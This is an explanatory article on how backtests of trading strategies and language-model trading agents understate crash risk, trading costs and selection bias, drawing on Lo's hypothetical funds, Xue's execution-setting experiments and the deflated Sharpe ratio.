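Estimates of the probability of rare events improve only slowly as the history gets longer. Lo (2001) shows in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that if an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data. The variance of the estimate is 0.05 × 0.95 divided by the number of years, which equals 0.01² at 475 years.

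The gap does the most damage to tests of strategies that earn steadily and lose rarely. Lo illustrates this with a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, which he ran on actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

| | The fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
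| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund only sells put options on the S&P 500. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, the strike, before a set date, much like an insurance policy. The fund collects the premium each month and keeps it as long as the index doesn't fall too far. Its strikes were about 7% below the index when it sold the options.

In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 31% while the index lost 14%. The fund had lost money in only two of the previous 79 months, and the larger loss was 2.8%. A backtest covering only 1993, 1995, 1996 or 1997 would have shown no losing months.

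Lo's record of the fund's positions shows that even the 1998 losses understate the risk. The fund started with $10 million and sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 when the index stood at 387. Each contract covers 100 times the index, so the fund was insuring about $89 million of stock, nearly nine times its capital. If the index had dropped 20% overnight, to about 310, the fund would have owed at least $50 per unit on 230,000 units, or about $11.6 million. Even after the $1.1 million it collected in premiums, it would have lost more than its entire capital. The S&P 500 fell 20.5% in a single day in October 1987, about four years before the simulation starts.

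An agent can take the same risk without trading options. Lo's second hypothetical fund only buys and sells shares. It holds 7,057 shares of one company at $40.00, 33,013 when the price falls to $36.50, and 2,441 when it rises to $41.25. Buying more as the price falls and selling as it recovers reproduces the returns of a fund that has sold a put. An agent that has learned to "buy the dip" follows a cruder version of the same rule. Nearly every dip recovers in a test period without a crash, so the backtest shows a series of small gains, but in a crash the agent has its largest position when the price is falling fastest.

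Diversification offers less protection than a backtest suggests. In another of Lo's examples, two funds have unrelated returns except on one day in a thousand, when the same shock hits both. The variance of that shock is ten times that of their ordinary returns. The correlation between the funds is 0.91 on such days but 0.01 over the whole record. Portfolios chosen by language models may be even less diversified than they look. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), models allocated money among 51 US stocks. They justified each position with reasons specific to the company but put large amounts into stocks that move together, and a separate risk-control program had to cut these positions. A portfolio of twenty stocks chosen this way may be as risky as one of four or five.

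### When buyers withdraw

The cost formulas for spread and impact do rise in a crash, provided the backtest feeds them that day's conditions. Suppose the hypothetical agent has to sell all twenty of its holdings at once, after daily volatility has risen from 2% to 8%, each stock's volume has halved, and the flat charge for the spread and other costs has risen in line with volatility:

| | Normal day | Crash |
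|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 2% | 8% |
| Daily volume per stock | $200 million | $100 million |
| Spread and other costs | 5 bp | 20 bp |
| Impact, $100,000 account | 0.7 bp | 3.8 bp |
| Impact, $100 million account | 21 bp | 119 bp |
| Total cost, $100,000 account | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Total cost, $100 million account | 0.26% | 1.4% |

For a small, unleveraged account that holds large stocks, even the cost of trading in a crash is minor next to the fall in prices. The large account pays more than five times its usual trading cost, in addition to a market loss.

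The impact formula goes wrong when volume rises, as it often does in a panic. On May 6, 2010, a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the futures then fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. But standing orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

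The square-root law divides by the square root of volume, so an eightfold increase in volume cuts the estimated impact by almost two thirds. If volatility had tripled at the same time, the formula would have given about the same cost as on a quiet day, even though 99% of the buyers had gone. A stress test should therefore use a stock's normal volume or less, however high the recorded volume is.

Participation caps have the same flaw. The mutual fund company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. As other traders' volume rose, the program sold faster, selling 35,000 contracts as prices fell. An AI agent that limits its orders to 1% of the current day's volume would also trade more in a panic, so its limit should use average daily volume from before the crash.

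### Forced selling

Borrowed money can keep a fall going after the original news has passed. Silver's price doubled in 2025 and rose more than 50% in January 2026 before crashing at the end of that month. The BIS attributes part of the crash to funds that promise a multiple of silver's daily return. Suppose such a fund has $100 million of capital and holds $200 million of silver. After a 10% fall, it has $80 million of capital and $180 million of silver, so it must sell $20 million of silver to hold twice its capital again.

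Exchanges also raised their margin requirements during the fall. If an exchange raises its margin from 10% to 15%, the highest leverage it allows drops from ten times to 6.7, and a trader with eight times leverage has to add money or sell. Backtests usually apply today's margin rules to the whole test period, but it's safer to assume that the requirement doubles in a crash.

The largest crypto liquidation on record began on October 10, 2025, after the US government unexpectedly announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Within a few hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about 1.6 million accounts (Garcia Seuma, *Where does the criticality live?*, 2026). Each forced sale pushed the price toward the next trader's liquidation level. Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high (*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, 2026). That drop would have liquidated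 a long position opened at the high with six-times leverage, and nearly liquidated one with five-times leverage.

Some traders also lost positions that were making money. On the exchange Hyperliquid, $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes left $304.5 million of losses that the liquidated traders' collateral didn't cover, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). In such cases exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which force-closes the positions of solvent traders on the other side. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest percentage profit times leverage, according to Campbell and colleagues.

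This matters for strategies that look nearly riskless in a backtest. An agent can buy a coin and short the same amount of its perpetual future, so that price moves cancel out and it collects the funding fees. In a crash, the short position makes large profits, and the exchange may close it. The agent keeps the profit so far but now holds the coin without a hedge. This exposes it to the large price risk that the strategy was designed to avoid, and the backtest never shows this. The agent doesn't always lose money as a result. An analysis that Campbell and colleagues cite found that the closed short positions on Hyperliquid had been bought back near the market's lows, so their owners did well.

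Option sellers can face a margin call even if the market recovers by the close. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Japan's TOPIX index lost 12% on August 5, 2024, amid forced selling and rising margins. Before US markets opened that day, the VIX jumped 180% to almost 66. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) found that a likely major cause was market makers widening their quotes, especially on put options. If the bid for a put stays at $1 and the ask rises from $1.20 to $5, the midpoint rises from $1.10 to $3. A broker that values accounts at the midpoint then shows the seller a loss of $1.90 per share, although nobody has traded. The VIX closed at about 39 that day, so daily closes show less than half of the rise.

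An agent may not be able to see these events coming in time to reduce its leverage. Garcia Seuma looked for warning signs in prices, leverage and order flow before seven bitcoin crashes between 2022 and 2025. Price fluctuations took longer and longer to fade before five of the crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news, including the record one. Only one sign appeared before every crash for which there was data, and it was too weak to warn of any single crash. *Slippage-at-Risk* argues that the thin order books behind the Hyperliquid losses were visible beforehand. The two findings are compatible, because a thin book can show how much damage a shock would do without showing when it will come.

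### Estimating rare losses

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only on a small share of days, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. The two measures rank Lo's option-selling fund and the S&P 500 differently. The fund's fifth-worst month out of 96, roughly the 5% point, was a loss of 2.8%, compared with 5.3% for the index, so value at risk makes the fund look about half as risky. The five worst months averaged a loss of 10.2% for the fund and 6.5% for the index, so expected shortfall correctly ranks the fund as riskier.

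It can do so only because the record includes 1998. Through July of that year, the fund's four worst months average a loss of about half a percent. A one-year test is even less reliable, because its 99% expected shortfall averages the losses of only two or three days.

Extreme value theory tries to estimate losses larger than any in the record. For a wide range of distributions, the losses beyond a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It has a scale β, which sets the typical size of the excess over the threshold, and a shape ξ, which sets how slowly the probability of larger losses declines. If a share k of days brings a loss above the threshold u, the loss that the portfolio exceeds with probability p is:

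loss = u + (β ÷ ξ) × ((k ÷ p)^ξ − 1)

Suppose a portfolio loses more than 3% on 1% of days, and the fitted scale is 1.2% and the shape 0.3. For the loss exceeded on one day in a thousand, or about once in four years, k ÷ p is 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10. Since 10^0.3 is 1.995, the loss is 3% + (1.2% ÷ 0.3) × 0.995, or about 7.0%. A normal curve with the same 99% point has a standard deviation of 3% ÷ 2.33 = 1.29%, so its 99.9% loss is only 3.09 × 1.29%, or 4.0%.

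The expected shortfall beyond the 3% threshold is u + β ÷ (1 − ξ), or 4.7%, compared with 3.4% under the normal curve.

These estimates depend heavily on the shape, especially for the rarest losses:

| | One day in 1,000 | One day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Shape 0.1 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Shape 0.3 | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| Shape 0.5 | 8.2% | 24.6% |

Ten years of data contain about 25 days beyond a 1% threshold. The standard error of the shape parameter ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) ÷ √25, or 0.26 when ξ is 0.3, so a shape of 0.1 can hardly be distinguished from 0.5. The true uncertainty is larger, because bad days come in clusters and the 25 days may represent only three or four crises. One year of an agent's returns contains only two or three such days, which is too few to fit the model. A researcher can fit it to a stock index with many decades of prices and scale the result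 by how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the index. This gives a useful estimate of losses in market crashes but leaves out crashes specific to the agent's strategy.

Block resampling produces many artificial years from one real one. The researcher cuts the record into blocks of, say, ten consecutive days and draws blocks at random, with repeats, until they fill a year. Drawing single days would break up the runs of bad days that cause deep drawdowns. A one-year record has only 25 separate ten-day blocks, and about a quarter of the artificial years will contain the worst one at least twice. If that block lost 8%, two occurrences together lose about 15%. The method is good for showing how much a drawdown depends on luck, but no artificial day can be worse than the worst real one.

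A crisis replay applies the price changes of a past crash to the agent's current holdings. Between February 19 and March 23, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 33.9%. An account with twice its capital in the index would have reached the 25% maintenance margin, the regulatory minimum for US stock accounts, after a fall of 33.3%. Its broker could have sold its shares on the last day of the crash, just before the recovery. Each replay covers only one event, and the S&P 500 had only four falls of more than 30% between 1987 and 2020. For stocks that didn't exist at the time, the researcher has to substitute similar companies. Keeping the holdings fixed avoids a problem with asking a language model to trade through March 2020, which is that its training data may include what happened next.

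Liquidity-adjusted value at risk adds the cost of selling to the loss in price. With the crash costs calculated above, a 3% value at risk becomes 3.2% for the hypothetical agent with $100,000 and 4.4% with $100 million. The method assumes that the bad price and the high cost come on the same day, which is realistic. *Slippage-at-Risk* takes the costs from current order books instead of past spreads. Both methods estimate crash costs from a handful of crash days or none. On May 6, 2010, the order book lost 99% of its buy orders between the morning and 2:45 p.m.

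### Simple stress scenarios

With so few data points, checking whether the account would survive a given shock is often more useful than estimating probabilities. The table applies this check to the hypothetical agent with no leverage, two-times leverage and five-times leverage. The two-times column uses the 25% margin for US stocks, and the five-times column uses the 1% margin from the crypto example. All three columns assume that the holdings fall with the market and that the agent doesn't trade.

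| Shock | No leverage | Two times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything falls 12% overnight | −12% | −24% | −60% |
| Everything falls 22% in the day and closes down 3% | −3% | −6% | Liquidated |
| Everything falls 34% over five weeks | −34% | Forced sale after losing 67% | Liquidated |
| One of the twenty holdings halves overnight | −2.5% | −5% | −12.5% |

The S&P 500 lost 12% on March 16, 2020, and 34% in the whole crash, so the first and third shocks have precedents. The shock sizes are still arbitrary, but a reader who thinks 12% is too mild can replace it with 20% and redo the arithmetic in a minute. The fitted model puts the loss expected on one day in 10,000 anywhere from 10% to 25%, depending on a parameter that 25 days of data can't estimate precisely, and this is much harder for a reader to notice.

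A rough estimate of how often a scenario occurs is enough to work out how much to subtract from the average return. If the agent loses 34% once in ten years, its average annual return falls by 3.4 percentage points, from 25% to 21.6% before trading costs. This averaging doesn't work for an agent that the exchange would liquidate, because the account has no later years in which to earn the money back.

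A backtest can also run the agent through a shock to see whether it sells at the bottom or keeps buying. Xue's testbed, TradeArena, tests agents under high trading costs, low liquidity, slow execution and fragile order books, and in 120 artificial markets that differ in volatility, jumps, trends and the frequency of extreme returns. This shows how the agent responds to its own losses and to orders that fill late or only in part. If the agent reads news, the researcher also has to write headlines that match the invented prices, or the agent will be given, for example, a 12% fall with no news to explain it.

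## Rerunning the comparison under several execution settings

Every charge added so far has a range of plausible values, and the value a researcher picks can decide which of two agents looks better. Suppose the hypothetical agent has a slower rival that earns 18% a year before costs and trades 10 times its capital, about a fifth as much. At 5 basis points per dollar traded, the agent leads by 22.5% to 17.5%. At 20 basis points it trails by 14.9% to 16.0%. The two tie at the crossover cost, which is the gap in gross return divided by the gap in turnover:

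crossover cost = (25% − 18%) ÷ (50.4 − 10) ≈ 17 bp

Rankings can also reverse in real comparisons. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), an equal-weight portfolio of 82 stocks has a lead of 21 basis points a year over a portfolio that trades less. If both records of trades stay fixed and only the cost rises, the ranking reverses at a cost of about 31 basis points.

Subtracting costs after a backtest assumes that the strategy would make the same trades whatever they cost. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) tested this with trading programs on Polymarket, a market for bets on events. With $1,000 of capital, subtracting fees afterwards gave the same result as rerunning the program with fees. With $20 and a 1% fee, one program had an estimated loss of $0.20 but lost $8.99 when rerun, because the fees used up cash it needed for later trades. Another program lost less than estimated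 because it could no longer afford some losing trades.

The error is larger for a strategy that takes costs into account. The strategy in *Multiperiod bond portfolio optimization with transaction costs using a Markov Decision process* (2026) cuts its total turnover from 6.34 to 1.10 as the transaction cost rises from zero to 1%. Multiplying the zero-cost turnover by 1% gives a cost of 6.3% of initial wealth, but the actual cost is 1.1%.

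An AI agent may not know its trading costs, but it sees its portfolio, so a partial or late fill can change its next decision. Xu and colleagues recommend first pricing a fixed record of trades, then doing a full rerun under any condition that changes the agent's fills, cash, information or later actions, including a delay.

### Twelve policies under six settings

In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Weicheng Xue measured how much the ranking of trading policies depends on the fill rule. Five policies used language models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received recent prices and volumes, its portfolio and feedback on its risk, and returned a number between −1 and 1 for each asset. Shared code turned these numbers into portfolio weights and orders. The other seven policies were simple rules, including buy-and-hold,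 momentum and random allocation.

Xue generated ten artificial price paths for each of three kinds of market (calm, highly volatile, and prone to sudden jumps), so no model could have memorized the prices. On every path, each policy started with $100,000, traded two assets and made 12 decisions under each of six settings. This took 2,160 runs, and another 302 measured how much the language models' answers vary, for a total of 2,462.

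| Setting | Delay | Cap, share of volume | Spread | Impact coefficient κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 1 bar | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wide spread | 1 bar | 5% | 20 bp | 0.15 |
| Long delay | 3 bars | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Low participation | 1 bar | 1% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 3 bars | 1% | 20 bp | 0.30 |

A bar is one period of price data. The simulator cancels any part of an order above the cap and sets the price as follows, with plus for purchases and minus for sales:

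fill price = close × (1 ± [spread ÷ 2 + 2 bp + κ × shares filled ÷ volume + 0.1 × (high − low) ÷ close])

The near-ideal setting leaves out the last term, and every setting adds a commission of 1 basis point. Suppose an asset closes at $100 after trading between $98.50 and $101.50, and a policy buys 350 shares out of a volume of one million. The high-low term costs 30 basis points and impact costs half a basis point. Including commission, the order costs about 33 basis points under the default setting and 3 under the near-ideal one. The high-low term, the largest cost here, is the same in all five stressed settings.

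Xue ranked the policies by average Sharpe ratio under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of policy pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

Kendall's tau between the policy rankings under the near-ideal and default settings was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. Of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve policies, about 6 swapped order in calm markets and about 26 in volatile ones. In 21 of those 26 swaps, a language model overtook a simple rule. In the volatile markets, the top five policies were all simple rules under near-ideal fills, but four of the top five used language models under default fills. DeepSeek's policy rose from ninth to second, and risk parity, a rule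 that balances the risk of the holdings, fell from first to sixth.

The language models traded slightly less often than the simple rules, and the default setting makes each trade more expensive. It also delays or blocks some trades, which can help a policy that trades too much. DeepSeek's average return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%, even though the language models had not started trading better.

Harsher settings didn't always change the ranking more. In volatile markets, tau was 0.39 with the wide spread, 0.58 with the long delay and 0.52 with the harsh combination. A policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of its change in rank. Because a ranking depends on how the same friction affects all the policies, Xue recommends rerunning all of them instead of adjusting one score at a time.

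### Why Sharpe rankings moved more than return rankings

In volatile markets, tau was 0.70 when Xue ranked the policies by total return and 0.21 when he ranked them by Sharpe ratio. Total return depends almost entirely on the account's final value, while the Sharpe ratio also depends on the path, which here consists of only 12 returns.

Suppose a strategy earns 1% on six days and nothing on another six. Its annualized Sharpe ratio is about 15, which is unrealistically high because the record is so short and favorable. Now suppose a one-bar delay turns two of the 1% gains into a 3% gain and a 1% loss. The returns still add up to 6%, but their standard deviation nearly doubles and the Sharpe ratio falls to about 8. In a test with 252 daily returns, two such changes would matter far less.

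### Mechanical effects and new decisions

A different fill changes the return directly and also changes the portfolio the model sees before its next decision. To separate the two effects, Xue recorded the decisions made under near-ideal fills and replayed them under default fills, using a smaller board of nine policies that included only DeepSeek's model. Tau was 0.56 with the recorded decisions and 0.44 when the policies made new decisions.

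Nine policies form 36 pairs, so these values correspond to 8 swapped pairs in the replay and 10 in the full rerun. Most of the reordering was therefore mechanical. The two extra swaps might come from the model reacting to a different portfolio, or from it giving a different answer when asked again. Xue says the experiment can't separate these two causes.

Querying the model again measurably changes the results, even when the execution settings are equivalent. At $100,000, no order came near either participation cap, so the default and low-participation settings were equivalent. Their taus still differed (0.21 and 0.27), but the difference disappeared when Xue reused the model's stored answers.

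### How far the result carries

The low agreement comes from a very small test, with two assets and 12 decisions, in which the leading policies were almost tied. Under default fills in volatile markets, the Sharpe ratios of the first- and fifth-placed policies differed by 0.53, while each policy's 95% interval was about four wide. In calm markets, the gaps between the leaders were larger and the rankings were steadier. Much of the reordering caused by the fill rule was therefore among policies that the test couldn't tell apart.

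The two headline figures for tau are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile markets and 0.48 to 0.94 in calm ones. The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference between the markets may be smaller than it looks.

Xue repeated the volatile test on the same 11 policies with different numbers of assets, and the rankings agreed much better with more assets. Tau was 0.24 with two assets, 0.71 with three and with five, and 0.85 with ten. Longer tests did not consistently improve agreement. On the nine-policy board, tau was 0.44 after 12 decisions, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60 and 0.89 after 120.

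Rankings also changed less on real prices. Xue ran the seven simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds and bitcoin, in one period from 2022 and one from 2025, with weekly decisions. Tau between the near-ideal and stressed rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so one to three of the 21 pairs of rules swapped order. The top three changed only under the wide spread. Xue left out the language models because their training data might include those years, so the study doesn't show how much their rankings would change on real prices.

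The models also had no tools, news or long-term memory, so a full trading agent might react more or less strongly to a changed portfolio. Four of the five models were accessed through a service that doesn't guarantee a fixed version.

### The same agent over five years

An earlier paper by Xue, from May 2026, shows a much larger effect on a single strategy. The agent followed fixed rules, without a language model, and made weekly decisions on trading the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026.

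| Run | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Rejected orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, ideal fills | 96.5% | 1.54 | 36.5% | 0 |
| Agent, realistic fills, risk control | 13.6% | 0.51 | 36.6% | 62 |
| Agent, realistic fills, no risk control | 7.5% | 0.49 | 51.0% | 221 |
| Buy-and-hold, realistic fills | 14.3% | 0.63 | 62.6% | 68 |

The paper describes the ideal run as the same agent with idealized execution, but doesn't state whether the risk control, which limits position sizes, stayed on. It probably did, because the largest drawdown is almost the same as in the realistic run with risk control and far smaller than in the run without it. In Xue's tests on artificial prices, the ideal run's figures also exactly match those of a run from a set in which only the simulator changed. If the control was off, the ideal run should be compared with the 7.5% return, and the gap is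 even larger.

The 83-point gap therefore probably comes from execution alone, but the realistic run adds commission, slippage, delay, volume limits and order rejections all at once. Part of the gap comes from positions the agent never held, and a per-trade charge can't reproduce that part.

Some of the gap may also come from excessive costs. The published formula for TradeArena, Xue's testbed, includes the high-low term, which grows with the length of a bar. If bitcoin trades in a 5% range over a day and a 15% range over a week, the term adds 50 basis points to an order on daily bars and 150 to the same order on weekly bars. In a sample of 500 bitcoin futures fills on TradeArena's benchmark card, 90% cost less than 2 basis points. TradeArena's documentation describes the default settings as stress assumptions, so the "realistic" costs here are assumed rather than measured. The agent's true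 return could be well above 13.6%.

The Sharpe ratios are too high in all four runs. A ratio of 1.54 with the reported volatility of 52.5% implies an average return of 81% a year, yet the account earned 96.5% in five years. The figures are consistent if the calculation annualized weekly returns as though they were daily, using √252 instead of √52. The corrected ratios are about 0.70 with ideal fills, 0.23 with realistic fills and risk control, and 0.29 for buy-and-hold, and the order of the runs stays the same.

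With realistic fills, the agent and buy-and-hold earned practically the same return, and the agent's drawdown was much smaller. Xue ran buy-and-hold only with realistic fills, so the table can't show how far the agent would lead if both had ideal fills.

### Choosing the settings

The researcher starts from a base setting, the best estimate of each cost, then changes one setting at a time, and finally several together. The table does this for the hypothetical agent and its slower rival, each with $10 million in capital. The base setting is 5 basis points for the spread and other costs, and an impact constant c of 1. Both strategies place orders worth 5% of their capital, and their profits build evenly over the holding period, which is ten trading days for the agent and fifty for the rival.

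| Change from the base | Agent | Slower rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| Every fill one day later | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Spread and other costs of 20 bp | 11.6% | 15.3% |
| Impact constant of 2 | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Capital of $100 million | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| One day later, 20 bp and impact constant of 2 | 5.7% | 14.3% |

The agent leads clearly only in the base setting. A participation cap of 1% of daily volume would change nothing at $10 million, where each order is 0.25% of volume, but at $100 million it would cut every order by more than half. The cap and the capital should therefore be varied together, as Xue's two equivalent settings show.

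**Delay** deserves its own test, even for a slow strategy, with values ranging from the earliest fill the agent can get to one full day later. In Xue's artificial markets, the rule-based agent earned 42.3% under the standard realistic setting, 38.3% with high costs, 41.7% with low liquidity and 27.6% with a long delay.

**The cost range** should be wide unless the researcher has measured the costs. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) assumed 3 basis points per trade as a rule of thumb. A detailed model of the same strategy at $100 million gave 12.4 basis points, including 8.4 of market impact. A range from half to five times the base cost would have included both. For the impact constant, 0.5 to 2 is a reasonable range because estimates differ so much.

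**Capital** should include the planned amount (for an agent with many customers, that of all their accounts together) and ten times that amount.

Recorded quotes and fills can narrow these ranges. On the 500 bitcoin fills, TradeArena's default formula was off by 3.2 basis points on average, and by 0.9 after calibration.

### Running the agent again

Replaying recorded decisions costs almost nothing, but fully rerunning a language-model agent is expensive. At one cent a call, a year's backtest of the hypothetical agent costs $353, and five runs under each of six settings cost about $10,600. A cheaper plan is to replay the decisions under every setting and rerun the agent several times only in the base setting and the harshest plausible one. Storing the model's answers and reusing them for identical prompts removes some of the noise between settings.

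All the agents need the same price paths, starting portfolio and decision times. The starting portfolio matters because buying the first positions from cash costs money. In the ranking study, Xue found that this cost accounted for part of buy-and-hold's loss under the harsh setting.

For each run, the researcher should record the agent's intended and filled orders, turnover, costs, return relative to a benchmark, Sharpe ratio and drawdown. Return alone may not show a change in risk. Before costs, all six optimized portfolios in *Revisiting Equity-Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* (2026) had smaller drawdowns than an equal-weight portfolio, but some lost this advantage as costs rose.

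### Reading a reversal

If two agents swap ranks when the recorded decisions are replayed, costs caused the swap, and the researcher can compare the crossover cost with what the account will probably pay. The hypothetical agent's crossover cost is 17 basis points, far above what a $100,000 account pays for large stocks, so the swap hardly matters at that size. A $100 million account pays about 26 basis points, so the slower rival is the better choice there.

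If the swap appears only in full reruns, the agent may have reacted to its changed portfolio, or the model may just have answered differently. Repeated runs under the same execution setting show how often variation in the model's answers alone causes a swap. If the Sharpe ranking swaps but the return ranking doesn't, a longer test is usually needed.

Results that improve when execution gets worse need the same caution. In a 40-hour test on 51 stocks, Xue's rule-based agent lost 1.4% under the standard setting and gained 2.0% with a longer delay. The late fills happened to leave it with better holdings that week, so the gain doesn't justify trading late.

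A ranking that never changes can also be wrong. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) tested a simple forecasting model in a clean version and in versions with deliberate timing errors, at costs from 0 to 50 basis points. The ranking stayed the same at every cost level. At 50 basis points, the clean version's Sharpe ratio on US stocks was −2.4, while a version with a timing error still had 14.7. Raising the assumed costs doesn't reveal that a backtest uses future information, so the researcher still needs to test the strategy with later fills.

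### When a lead is too small

A lead means little if it disappears within the plausible range of costs, or if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same agent. Wang's repeated runs differed by about five percentage points, more than twice the hypothetical agent's lead of 2.3 points in the base setting.

Even a lead that survives every execution setting can be market luck. If the difference between the two strategies' returns has a volatility of 10% a year, the average difference estimated from one year of data has a standard error of 10 percentage points. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, it would take about 75 years of data to establish a true lead of 2.3 points a year, and one year to establish a lead of 20 points.

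A strategy with a large lead can stay ahead even when only it pays trading costs. In *TradingMoE* (2026), a stock-trading system returned 36.3% at a cost of 10 basis points, double its default, while its best competitor returned 30.7% at zero cost. Costs alone therefore can't explain the lead, although the test covers only one market history. The system's profit disappeared at about 28 basis points, while its two strongest active competitors stopped being profitable at 13 to 14.

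## Comparing backtests with live results

A strategy can stay ahead in a backtest under every execution setting and still disappoint in live trading. Omitted costs are only one possible cause. The researcher may have kept the luckiest of many versions or tested in a period that happened to suit the strategy. Other investors may have since copied the idea. The backtest may also have used information from the future, including facts about the test period that a language model learned in training. Several studies have followed strategies beyond their backtests and measured how far the results fell, and some of their designs make it possible to separate these causes.

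### 888 amateur strategies

The website Quantopian, now closed, let anyone write and backtest trading programs. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 of these programs, each with at least six months of results on market data that its author had not used. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility, drawdown and whether the program hedged its positions were better predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation.

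The more backtests an author had run on a program, the further its later results fell short of the backtests. Trading costs don't depend on how often someone reruns a test, so this pattern suggests that authors adjusted their programs until they happened to fit past prices. The study doesn't measure how much trading costs contributed to the shortfall. Copying by competitors can't explain much of it, because Quantopian kept the programs' code private.

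The winner of Quantopian's first trading contest explained in the online discussion of the paper how he had built his program. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of the backtest period, bought those, and tuned one parameter to make the drawdown look small. The program did very well during the one-month contest and very badly afterwards, when the market turned.

In the same discussion, Wiecki recommended using a backtest mainly to check that a strategy is built properly, for example that it doesn't bet on a single sector. To judge whether the strategy makes money, he advised authors to set aside the latest six months of data, run the strategy on them once at the very end, and drop it if it fails.

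### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

A one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, so most worthless strategies land between −1 and 1. But a researcher who tries 100 of them and keeps the best will on average be looking at 2.5. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio of the winner when none of the strategies has any merit and their returns are unrelated:

| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years | Ten years |
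|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.02 |

The winner's true Sharpe ratio is still zero, so its live Sharpe ratio will average 2.5 lower than in the backtest, even if the backtest charged every cost correctly.

The hypothetical agent's Sharpe ratio of 1.67 looks good if it came from a single attempt. If its developer tried ten prompts over the same year and kept the best, the expected Sharpe ratio from luck alone would be 1.54. A longer test reduces this effect, but slowly. With five years of data, about 45 attempts are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to reach after relatively few attempts. Analysts rarely report how many attempts they made, so a reader usually can't tell which row of the table applies.

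The developer of an AI agent can change its prompt, memory settings, roles, model and stopping rule. Each change counts as another attempt if the developer looks at the test result before choosing. Xu and colleagues cite FinMem, whose published risk-appetite setting is the one with the highest return during the test itself. FinMem's developers also ran the agent five times and applied a significance test, but neither step corrects for choosing the setting this way.

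### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado devised the deflated Sharpe ratio to correct for such choices. It also corrects for returns that don't follow a normal curve, as Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) explains. The first step is to work out what the best of N worthless versions would be expected to reach:

threshold = s × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

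Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the versions tried, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For 100 versions, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.9963) is 2.68, so the threshold is 2.53 times s.

The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with this threshold and divides the difference by its uncertainty:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²) )

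T is the number of returns. SR and the threshold must cover the same time period as each return, so with daily data the yearly figures are divided by √252. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur and is 3 for a normal distribution. Φ converts the result into a probability, and the usual minimum is 95%.

The hypothetical agent has 252 daily returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.67, or 0.105 a day. With normally distributed returns and an s of 1 a year, the outcome depends on how many versions the developer tried:

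| Versions tried | Threshold, per year | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 54% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 20% |

The shape of the returns matters much less here. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the first figure only from 95% to 94%.

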